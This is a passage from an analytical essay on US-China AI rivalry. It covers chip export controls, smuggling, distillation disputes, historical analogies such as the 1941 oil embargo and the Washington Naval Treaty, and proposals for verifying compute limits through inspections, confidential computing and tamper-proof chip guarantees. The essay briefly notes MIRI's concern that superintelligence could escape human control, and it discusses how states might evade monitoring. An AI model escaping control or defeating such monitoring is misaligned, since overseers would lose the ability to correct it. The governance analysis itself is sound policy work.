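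A state that is good at hassling can also embolden its rising rival. In 1998 the United States bombed Iraqi weapons sites for four days after Saddam Hussein turned away inspectors. Schram suggests that this success led Saddam to expect more limited strikes, rather than an invasion, if he kept obstructing inspectors. A state has good reason to expand its weapons programme if it thinks even a large expansion would raise the risk of war only slightly. Beijing may similarly expect that a larger AI effort would bring nothing worse than tighter chip rules. The United States probably loses little deterrence as a result, since a threat of war over AI was never very believable between nuclear powers.

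### A barrier that the rising state keeps

Trade restrictions can also help keep the peace in another way, without slowing the power shift. Liu and Wen, in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, model a trade war instead of a military one. Two states divide the gains from a shared market in each period. The declining state can start a trade war, and the winner takes the whole market for good. The rising state controls a trade barrier that shrinks the market, and it can permanently remove the barrier at any time. It may do better to keep the barrier for a while, because the declining state then has less to gain from a trade war.

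Take the earlier example, in which the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and it needs 4.2 units today when there is only 1 to divide. War costs it 1 unit in total. Now suppose that the barrier cuts the market to a fraction h of its full value, and that a trade war would make this permanent. War is then worth 7h − 1 to the declining state. Peace can offer it at most h today, and later periods are worth another 1.8, because the rising state will remove the barrier once power has shifted. Peace is possible if

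h + 1.8 ≥ 7h − 1

so h must be no more than about 0.47. The barrier has to destroy more than half of the market's value, but only for one period. With h at 0.45, and a trade war that also costs the rising state 1 unit, peace is worth 7.3 to the rising state and war only 2. It gladly puts up with the barrier.

Liu and Wen use the model to explain why the United States tolerated China's growth for decades and then started a trade war in 2018. High trade barriers kept the market small until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. After the barriers fell, trade and Chinese power grew quickly, and the United States had more to gain from fighting over the market. The timing fits the model, but it is weak evidence for the role of trade barriers because so much else changed over those years. Liu and Wen also expected the pandemic and the economic trouble after it to ease the conflict,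 at least for a time, but Washington introduced the chip controls in October 2022.

These controls are closer to the model's trade war than to its protective barrier. There the rising state keeps the barrier, which has no effect on the balance of power, whereas Washington restricts chips to change that balance. Beijing's refusal to admit the H200 chips looks more like the barrier, since China is limiting a trade it could open, though it seems to want independence rather than to reassure Washington.

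### How much have the controls slowed China?

The controls have made chips scarcer in China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Even so, that December DeepSeek came close to the best American models with a model trained on about 2,000 H800s, which the 2022 rules had allowed. The best Chinese models still seem to be months rather than years behind the American ones.

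Smuggling has weakened the controls considerably. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He wrote in his testimony that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He also said that Nvidia had no proof against Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of the inquiry, although Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

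The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is around a million chips, well above the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. This is only one firm's estimate, and smugglers try to hide the trade. The Senate hearing left the true number open, and McGuire (2026) discusses it in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* for the Council on Foreign Relations.

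Renting AI computing power was also important, and SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. The licensed trade was small compared with the wider AI boom. Nvidia's licensed sales to China, at $2.4 billion a quarter, came to less than $10 billion a year, while the International Energy Agency expected five major technology companies to invest about $700 billion in 2026, not all of it in chips.

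China's own chips have not yet replaced those the controls restrict. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. But the controls also give Huawei and its competitors customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Castellano (2026) argues in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* that this may help them more than subsidies did. The article is investment commentary and its $70 billion figure is a guess about future sales, but Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia's H200 suggest that it sees the same opportunity. The controls may therefore slow China for some years but make it harder to slow after that.

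### The dispute over distillation

Chinese companies can also make up for a shortage of chips by learning from American models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can take far less computing than reaching the same ability alone. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an "industrial scale" since late 2024.

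China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a normal practice that American companies use too, sometimes on Chinese models. The spokesperson accused Washington of wanting a "computing power monopoly" and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but said China was still willing to hold talks on AI.

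Both governments have an interest in how people explain Chinese progress, and their statements do not settle how much of it comes from distillation. If Chinese models are good mainly because of distillation, the chip controls may be working better than they appear to be, and the remaining security gap is at the American companies that sell access to their models. If Chinese developers are making most of the progress themselves, the controls are achieving less.

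Distillation can make up for a shortage of chips in training models but not in running them, so the controls may limit how much China can use AI more than they limit the quality of its best models. That makes the power shift hard to judge from test scores. It also means a successful campaign against distillation would add to the American lead when Beijing already fears that lead.

### The oil embargo of 1941

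The best-known warning about economic pressure is the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. Japan had been at war in China for four years and bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets. American officials then refused to release money for oil, which turned the freeze into an embargo. Japan had reserves for perhaps two years. Its leaders could withdraw from their conquests to restore the supply, or they could seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies while the navy still had fuel. They attacked in December, although several of them doubted that Japan could win a long war.

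The embargo made Japan a rapidly declining state. Giving in would not have removed the danger, since the United States could have stopped the oil again whenever it had a new demand. Monteiro and Debs argue that a dominant economic power cannot credibly promise not to exploit its position. They expect this problem to be worse when the weaker state has a smaller sphere of influence, and Japan's empire had very little oil. But the embargo does not explain the war by itself. It was a response to Japanese expansion, and Japan's leaders might have avoided war by giving up some of their gains.

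The comparison between chip controls and the oil embargo on Japan fails in several ways. An oil embargo eventually stops a navy because the navy burns its oil, but installed chips keep working for years, so chip controls only slow the growth of China's computing power. The controls also leak far more than the embargo did. Japan could hope to capture a replacement supply of oil, but captured chip factories might be useless to an invader because they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers. China also has nuclear weapons, and its economy is much larger relative to America's than Japan's was. Perhaps the most telling difference is that Beijing has left hundreds of thousands of legal chips in Hong Kong, when a government that felt as trapped as Japan's did would have taken them.

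The chip controls are worse than the oil embargo in one respect, though, because Washington has never told Beijing what it could do to have them lifted. Japan knew roughly what the United States wanted, which was for it to withdraw from its conquests. Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead sets no point at which the chip controls would end.

### Time for a deal, or proof of bad faith?

Supporters of the controls can say that a few years' delay might allow the United States and China to reach an agreement, if AI would otherwise give China a sudden advantage or if an even race would leave neither side room for caution. Washington can also offer to relax the controls, and Trump's decision on the H200 after his 2025 summit showed that it was willing to do so.

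The arrangement brought the American government a share of the revenue, but no known Chinese limit on AI. Beijing did not want many of the chips on those terms. It had watched Washington stop chip sales in April 2025 and reverse itself in July, and it could expect another reversal once Chinese companies relied on American supplies. A president also cannot bind a successor, and Congress is already considering further controls, so the offer of chips has its own commitment problem.

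Renting chips to Chinese companies might be a better bargaining tool than selling them. The United States cannot take back a chip in a Chinese data centre if China breaks an agreement, but if a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, the operator can cut off access within minutes. Licensed rental could therefore reward China only for as long as it keeps its side of a deal. China would still have to trust the United States not to cut it off without cause, but it would risk less if it relied on rented chips for only part of its needs. The November rule leaves room for such licences, though BIS wrote it to restrict access and has not proposed using it this way.

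Beijing takes a much darker view of the controls. If the United States is the rising state in AI, the controls widen a power shift rather than prevent one, and they move China closer to the severe case in the table. They also make it harder to believe an American promise to use a lead with restraint, because the same government is working to increase that lead. Even Huang, who lobbied for sales to China, told the Senate that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. An official in Beijing might take that as a permanent policy, whichever party is in power.

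The controls have damaged trust, but the damage is easy to exaggerate. China was trying to make its own advanced chips long before 2022, and it would have had reason to doubt American promises even without the controls. The two readings also depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as how large a lead the controls will produce and whether that lead will matter much. The controls seem most likely to keep the peace if they stay moderate and Washington says what would end them. So far, Washington has often changed how strict they are but has barely changed their stated purpose.

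### Taiwan

TSMC makes most of the world's best AI chips, including Nvidia's H200s, in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. An invasion or blockade would probably stop production. As long as China could buy freely from TSMC, it had an economic reason to leave the island alone. The United States began to cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and the chip controls have since kept the best AI chips from all Chinese companies. A war over Taiwan would therefore set back Chinese AI less, which weakens one of China's reasons to prefer a peaceful bargain.

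The United States would lose more than China if a blockade cut off chips from Taiwan. If a growing American AI lead depends on those chips, China could halt it with a blockade, without having to find or strike American data centres. This form of preventive action becomes more attractive the more Beijing fears that lead. It would also be among the most dangerous, because both governments care so much about the island and neither could easily back down.

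Several things reduce the risk that China will attack Taiwan to cut off the American chip supply. China still gets many other goods from Taiwan, and TSMC's factories there also make the smuggled and rented Nvidia chips that Chinese AI companies use. A war would also endanger China's other foreign trade. China's claim to Taiwan is far older than the AI industry, and nothing suggests that chips now decide its policy. But the controls encourage China to build its own chip factories, and the United States is subsidising new ones at home so that it depends less on Taiwan. If both succeed, each will have one less economic reason to avoid a war there. China's incentive to interrupt the supply would be greatest if it learned to manage without TSMC before the United States did.

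## Proposals for verifying AI agreements: what inspection can and cannot cure

Export controls are meant to slow a rival without its consent. If the United States and China instead agreed to limit their AI, each would want to know whether the other was complying. Verification can provide that knowledge, so it directly addresses an information problem. It can also help with a commitment problem, but only if it works before power has shifted.

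### What a rival can see

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney argues that competition over AI involves both of the problems Fearon described. States have long misled each other about their strength. The Soviet Union reportedly had the same fighter planes circle back over its military parades so foreign observers would count them twice. With AI, rivals can see each other's data centres but not their algorithms, and judging a rival's progress will be even harder if companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. Spies in the leading project could provide some of the missing information.

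Delaney thinks more openness would probably make war less likely, but admits that it could backfire, because a government that learns more about a rival's AI may become more worried. Openness also would not bind a government to its promises about the future.

Suppose the United States and China agree that whichever builds superintelligence first will share the profits and leave the other's government alone. Inspectors work in every data centre and miss nothing. The United States builds it first, gains a decisive strategic advantage and later stops paying. The inspectors report the breach the same day, but nobody can do anything about it. Delaney thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would more likely than not gain such an advantage. A reader who had studied the question replied that the chance was below 10%. If the reader is right, other countries could usually punish the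 breach, so the inspectors' report would still matter.

Inspections are more useful for a treaty that prevents the shift in power, such as a limit on the compute used to train a model, because the other side can still respond if inspectors find cheating.

Delaney also hopes that advances in lie detection might show whether leaders intend to follow the treaties they sign. But this would show only what they intend when tested. The worker in Fearon's example sincerely meant to stay after her training, and a sincere president may later change course or leave office.

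### How early is early enough?

Nuclear inspectors use the idea of a breakout time, which is roughly how long a state would need to make a nuclear weapon. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, note that it affects how often inspections must take place. Applied to AI, the idea gives a condition that any agreement to prevent a power shift has to meet:

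time to detect + time to respond < time a violator needs to gain a dangerous lead

The response has to take effect within that time. It is not enough for a government to announce it.

Suppose a violator needs 12 months of secret work to gain a dangerous lead. Inspectors visit every three months and take two months to confirm a violation. The other state then needs five months to restart its own programme and close the gap. Detection and response together take at most 10 months, so the agreement can hold. If better algorithms let the violator finish in six months, the same arrangements fail.

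| Arrangement | Detect and confirm | Respond | Total | Violator needs 12 months | Violator needs 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits every three months | 5 months | 5 months | 10 months | In time | Too late |
| Monthly visits | 3 months | 5 months | 8 months | In time | Too late |
| Monthly visits and a programme on standby | 3 months | 2 months | 5 months | In time | In time |

More frequent visits can make the agreement work in the six-month case only if the other state also keeps chips and staff ready to restart quickly. But a state with a programme on standby could also cheat faster, so this readiness may shorten the time that the agreement depends on.

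Inspectors may also miss violations. Suppose they have a 30% chance of detecting a violation on each monthly visit, and confirming it and responding takes another four months. If the violator needs 12 months, eight visits come early enough, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94%. If the violator needs six months, only two visits come early enough, and the chance falls to 51%. That is slightly below the roughly 52% needed, in the earlier example of a race with a 10% risk of disaster, to deter a state that valued victory 50% more than mutual restraint.

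Confirming a violation may be the slowest step, because the evidence will often be ambiguous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors could first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and then demand more access or a temporary pause. These steps reduce the risk of punishing an innocent state, but a guilty one can use them to gain time. Negotiators can compensate by setting the limits well below the level they consider dangerous, so that a violator has further to go before reaching it.

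### When inspection gives away too much

States seldom agree to inspections, which is puzzling if inspections can deter cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse because inspectors would see more than whether the state is arming. They reject the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, because a state can always prove that it is not arming by letting the other side inspect.

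In their model, one state promises not to arm and another watches it. A secret attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ in each period. If it has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ. When each state relies only on its own means of watching, an agreement is possible if

d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k

S is the total the agreement saves the two sides, and so the most it can offer the first state for complying. G is how much better off that state would be with the new weapons than with no agreement, k is the cost of one attempt, and d is again the value of the next period relative to this one. The left side is what the state expects to lose by cheating, since its reward for complying ends if the attempt succeeds or the other side detects it. The right side is its temptation to cheat.

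With d = 0.9, S = 2, G = 6 and k = 0.1, a 16% chance of detection is enough to deter a secret attempt that has a 10% chance of success per period. If the chance of success is 30%, detection must be 78% likely. Above about 35%, even certain detection does not deter the attempt, because it succeeds too often before the other side can react. Coe and Vaynman assume that success in any single period is unlikely. This assumption suits most weapons programmes but could fail for AI that improved itself rapidly.

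Inspections make violations easier to detect, but inspectors may also learn how to attack the state they inspect. Suppose two evenly matched states equally split a disputed good worth 1 per period, and war would reduce each one's payoff by 0.1 per period. Fighting is worth 0.4 to each, so both prefer their half. If one learns enough from its inspections to raise its chance of winning to 0.65, fighting is worth 0.55 to it, more than its half, so it will demand more or attack. The inspections themselves have shifted power, and the inspecting state cannot credibly promise to ignore what it has learned.

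Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several arms races. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany remained weaker, but Britain resisted them because they would have revealed weaknesses in its own forces. Saddam Hussein obstructed the most intrusive inspections because he thought the United States would use them to help overthrow him. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside the other's territory, and allowed inspections only in the rare cases where they revealed little beyond compliance.

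How much certainty states demand also depends on the stakes. Harack and colleagues note that governments took decades to conclude the Chemical Weapons Convention because they first wanted a way to verify it. Governments accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without one, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. A government that expects AI to be decisive would presumably insist on very reliable verification but would also have a great deal to hide. Politics may sometimes make agreement easier. According to New Books Network's page on Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the book argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

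### The "dead zone" and an AI cartel

In their chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say they think the trade-off is so severe for AI that ordinary arms control cannot work. They place AI in a "dead zone", where military and civilian uses look almost the same and both are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but one who had to find out what an AI model was for might need to see its algorithms, its training data and the armed forces' plans for using it. Their earlier *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines how civilian uses complicate arms control in general.

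They therefore propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI itself. They cite rockets as a precedent. In the early 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. Later they put missiles in remote underground silos to protect them from attack, while civilian launchers stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. These choices made the two kinds of rocket easy to tell apart, although nobody made them for arms control.

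Vaynman and Volpe want a cartel of leading states and AI companies to create such differences deliberately. Military systems might carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or be developed at sites with no connection to civilian networks. Members would audit one another and share military AI only with countries that accepted the same standards. Companies might join because governments are valuable customers, because exclusion would be costly, or because states would pay part of the cost of compliance. American chemical firms had similar reasons to support the Chemical Weapons Convention, since exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

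The cartel might make an arms race less secretive, but it would do little about the most dangerous power shift, in which an AI system that improves itself in a commercial data centre could transform the balance of power before anyone puts it in a weapon. A state could also cheat by leaving the watermark off. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that cooperation requires any secret lead to be short and its benefits limited, and that the first state to reach AGI must not gain a massive advantage over its rivals. They expect the United States and China to remain roughly level and breakthroughs to stay fairly public, but under those conditions the commitment problem would be mild even without the cartel.

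Their case against limiting AI directly is that inspectors cannot check compliance without seeing secrets. Two large technical studies published in July 2025 dispute this, at least for data centres.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues consider rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Each state would declare its large data centres and what it ran on them. Inspectors would then check that the declared work took place as described and followed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centres were missing from the list.

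A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors have a 90% chance of exposing a false report but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state will build the data centre. Baker and colleagues therefore look for six largely independent layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
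|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they do | Limited versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that passes between chips | Needs suitable devices and ways to interpret the data |
| Analogue sensors | Meters compare power use and other signals with the declared work | Needs better methods, and sensors in many data centres |
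| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations in confidence | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff about agreed subjects | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and surveillance | Already in use |

A developer would declare how it trained a model, and inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen parts of the training on chips they trust to see whether they get nearly the same result. This tests the declaration, but the data centre could still have trained a second model that the developer never mentioned. Power meters help to rule that out, because chips that did extra work would have used more electricity than the declared training needed. Inspectors would also track samples of chips from the factory onwards to catch hidden data centres. None of these methods is exact,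 so they could miss a violation small enough to fall within the margin of error.

Security features in the chips would give the clearest view, but they are the hardest to trust. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security module made by Intel. If the features in existing chips proved unsafe, states might have to replace the chips, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because engineers can add them to existing data centres and both sides can examine their design.

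The methods that rely on people need the least preparation. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with work on Gemini, so a large violation would be hard to keep secret. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report a violation. A government could also choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely.

In the study's main text, Baker and colleagues rank the layers by readiness but do not estimate how many years they would take. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could come first, while the technical layers would remain easy to evade until researchers made substantial progress. When the study was written, funding for this work was tiny compared with what technology companies invest in AI. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the main hardware approaches, and another $2 million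 to $10 million that funders expected to give for related work.

Baker and colleagues, like Rendall and colleagues, expect better technology eventually to make violations too small for inspectors to notice. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against what will later become widely available. For a declining state, that would delay the power shift and perhaps make it smaller.

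### Checking the work without seeing it

Harack and colleagues focus on how to check a computation without revealing it. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training across many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, and the agreement covers secret military work. Their scheme has three steps.

First, while a state's data centre is running, trusted hardware produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for each piece of data. The code reveals nothing about the data, but it won't match if anyone later substitutes different data. Next, the state sends the real data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Finally, computers there check the data against the codes and run the other side's tests. Only the results leave the neutral centre, perhaps just a pass or a fail. The tests stay secret too, because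 a state that knew them could prepare a model to pass.

The trusted hardware could be the chips themselves, using a feature called confidential computing that some leading AI chips already have, or it could be new equipment attached to the network. Harack and colleagues think developers might design, build and install the new equipment in as little as several months of focused work, although they say its cost and difficulty at scale remain uncertain. Adding new security features to chips would take much longer, because the new chips would need several years to make up a meaningful share of all AI computing.

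They judge that states could already verify some agreements, such as one to pool resources in a joint project, but could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute. That would probably become possible after about five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. Rules on AI in weapons would remain hard to verify even then, because weapons move around and armed forces will not want outsiders to examine them. They therefore largely share Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about weapons. Their proposals for data centres are a plausible answer to that pessimism, but no one has shown that the verification would work against a great power determined to defeat it.

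All these estimates assume that governments want the system to work, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also assumes strong political will. The paper uses a limit on training compute as a stand-in for better rules, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to specify those rules. Inspectors could therefore verify perfectly that a state had kept to its limit and still miss a dangerous model that needed less compute.

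*AI Verification* (Harack, April 2026) reported that confidential computing was becoming more widely available in new chips and was probably good enough to begin verifying ordinary commercial AI. Harack described a demonstration, apparently a pilot that Baker and colleagues mentioned in 2025, in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic could all inspect the code being run while each kept its own data private. He warned against relying on the same technology to protect state secrets from the United States or China, and still expected a more complete system to take a few years. Researchers have also continued to look for lessons in nuclear inspection. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the nuclear agency's methods one by one.

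If one country could gain a decisive lead in the few years before the technical verification system is ready, an agreement would have to rely on spies, whistleblowers, interviews and satellite images. Governments that might want an agreement later therefore have a reason to pay for the equipment now, even if they do not yet trust each other enough to sign one.

A finished system would still work only as long as each state let it operate. Nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same approach for AI. A state that disconnected the sensors or expelled the inspectors would then alert its rivals almost immediately. The warning would protect them only if they could respond before the state gained a dangerous lead.

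## Naval ratios and AI development caps: agreements that prevent the shift

States could prevent a dangerous shift in power by limiting the sources of power, so that neither side becomes strong enough to break its other promises safely. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why rising states don't always do this. In Fearon's basic model, states bargain over territory or money while power shifts on its own, but real states also bargain over weapons, bases and troop positions. In the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers negotiated over missiles that would have strengthened the Soviet Union as soon as they were ready to fire.

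Chadefaux starts with a two-period version of the usual problem. The rising state makes the offers, war costs each side c once, and d is again the value of the next period relative to this one. If the rising state's chance of winning a war is p₁ now and p₂ in the next period, peace is possible only if

p₂ ≤ [(1 + d)p₁ + (1 − d)c]/d

With p₁ = 0.3, c = 0.1 and d = 0.9, the limit on p₂ is about 0.64. This is looser than the limit in Fearon's model because the declining state suffers the loss for only one period. If the rising state's chance of winning will jump to 0.7, the two states will fight even if the rising state offers everything it has today.

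He then lets the two states divide their military resources as well as the territory, and the division they agree on now determines each side's chance of winning a war in the next period. The rising state can offer to hold its chance of winning at 0.6. The declining state can believe this offer because the rising state will have only that much strength when they next bargain. War never happens in this version, however large the shift would otherwise have been. The rising state also loses nothing by limiting itself. In the example, peace is worth 0.67 to it and war 0.47, whether it holds its chance at 0.6 or at 0.3. The less power it keeps, the less it has to concede to the declining state at the start.

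This solution assumes that the agreed division lasts until the next period. A navy that scraps a battleship is weaker for years, because a replacement takes years to build. If a state could rebuild overnight, scrapping the ship would give its rival no more assurance than a promise.

Chadefaux gives several other reasons why such bargains fail. Some kinds of power are hard to reduce in small steps. A state's first nuclear weapon, for instance, changes its position so sharply that the state may concede too much by giving it up and too little by keeping it. Other kinds, such as factories, also make a country rich, and China might refuse to slow its economy to reassure its neighbours. He shows that when wealth and power come from the same source, war can follow if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one, because the rising state won't give up much today for later gains.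 A state that disarms to satisfy one rival also becomes weaker against others. And leaders who make concessions may face a backlash at home, or lose office to someone who rejects those concessions.

Successful bargains of this kind can also be hard to see. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack, but no treaty recorded this limit.

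### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, Britain still had the largest navy, but the United States had the larger economy and had announced plans to build a fleet "second to none". Japan was also expanding its navy quickly. In 1919 Edward House, President Wilson's adviser, wrote that relations between Britain and the United States were beginning to resemble those between Britain and Germany before the war.

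The United States invited the other naval powers to Washington, and in 1922 it and four of them agreed to limit the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
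| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

With a few exceptions, nobody could start a new capital ship for ten years, and no new one could exceed 35,000 tons. The United States, the rising state, destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

The United States gave up less than this suggests, because Congress was reluctant to pay for the rest of the fleet. Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage and accepted 60%, partly because its navy already took nearly a third of the government's budget. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan the strongest power in its own waters. The negotiators also had trouble deciding which ships were already finished. Japan insisted on keeping the new battleship *Mutsu*, and the others agreed only after the United States and Britain had each secured two more modern ships.

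The Washington treaty limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not how many a country could build. The navies soon competed in cruisers of the largest permitted size, and some of Japan's exceeded it. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits on fleet size to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but many Japanese officers and nationalists saw it as a betrayal. Later that year a gunman shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi, whose government had signed it. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits ended two years later.

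None of the five countries in the Washington Naval Treaty fought another while it was in force. Historians generally credit the treaty with stopping an expensive battleship race between Britain and the United States, though it is much less clear that it prevented a war between them. They disagree more about its effect on Japan, which seized Manchuria in 1931 while it was in force. Critics say the treaty encouraged the democracies to neglect their navies, and the United States did stay below its limits for years. Defenders reply that Japan could never have kept its fleet at 60% of the size of an unrestricted American one, so the treaty held back the United States more than Japan.

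The treaty also did not limit American industry. In 1940 Congress authorised an enormous expansion of the fleet, and Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70% of America's strength in 1941 to about 30% in 1944. That forecast and the oil embargo made 1941 look like Japan's last good chance to go to war. The naval treaties had therefore postponed a power shift without removing its cause, although a fourteen-year delay would be long by the standards of AI.

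### Freezes, caps and ratios

A limit on AI could be a freeze, which stops every country where it is, a cap, which sets the same ceiling for all, or a ratio, which fixes how much each may have relative to the others. Suppose one country has 10 units of computing power for AI and its rival has 4.

| Design | Precedent | Leader's limit | Follower's limit | Who is likely to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
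| Freeze | SALT I (1972) froze the number of strategic missile launchers | 10 | 4 | The follower |
| Cap at 5 | START I (1991) allowed each side 6,000 deployed warheads | 5 | 5 | The leader |
| Ratio of 10 to 6 | Washington Naval Treaty | 10 | 6 | Both, for different reasons |

A freeze also gives each country a reason to build faster before it takes effect, as the argument over the *Mutsu* showed. A ratio can let both sides grow, but the follower has to agree in writing to stay behind, as Japan did for about a dozen years.

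What an agreement counts matters as much as the limits it sets. Most AI proposals limit training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Miotti and Wasil drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a longer draft. Its researchers think superintelligence built with current methods would probably escape human control.

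### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission. Some leading models had already been trained above the 10²⁴ cap when the draft appeared in November 2025. DeepSeek, for example, had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model.

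Under the draft, people could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP. The draft would therefore cap new models and nearly freeze existing ones. A country with the best models when it took effect would keep some of that advantage.

The treaty would give governments 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so it would be hard to break the ban with a smaller, undeclared cluster. The treaty would also prohibit designing better AI chips and doing research that made general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would allow work on narrower uses, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

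If a state broke the rules, others would normally begin with sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the rest would have agreed in advance not to treat this as aggression. Scher and colleagues state this explicitly because they think clear consequences deter violations better. They also require the attacker to state what would end its operation, and forbid it to use the violation as an excuse for conquest or regime change.

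These rules look much stronger against a small country than against the two leaders. The United States and China would each have a veto on the treaty's governing council, which must agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspected site. As drafted, either could block an inspection of itself. The other could still act alone on its own intelligence, but it would then be threatening to attack a nuclear power, which raises the same problems that defeated the case for mutual sabotage.

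The withdrawal clause has a similar weakness. A departing state must first give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, but a government that wants to leave to build superintelligence has no reason to comply. Scher and colleagues recognise the problem and mention stronger options, such as letting each country permanently shut off the other's chips, or placing important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Those data centres would be hostages in the sense used here.

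### Limits built into the chips

Another approach would build enforcement of the agreement into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second chip called a guarantee processor. This processor would monitor all data and instructions passing in and out, and could certify that training a model took less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the exact amount. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase the secret keys it uses to sign such statements, and might permanently disable the AI chip.

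The processor could also enforce rules. It might stop a large training run unless several governments had approved it with digital signatures, or stop the chip altogether unless its owner installed an approved update every three months. Both sides could study the design and watch the factories. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules.

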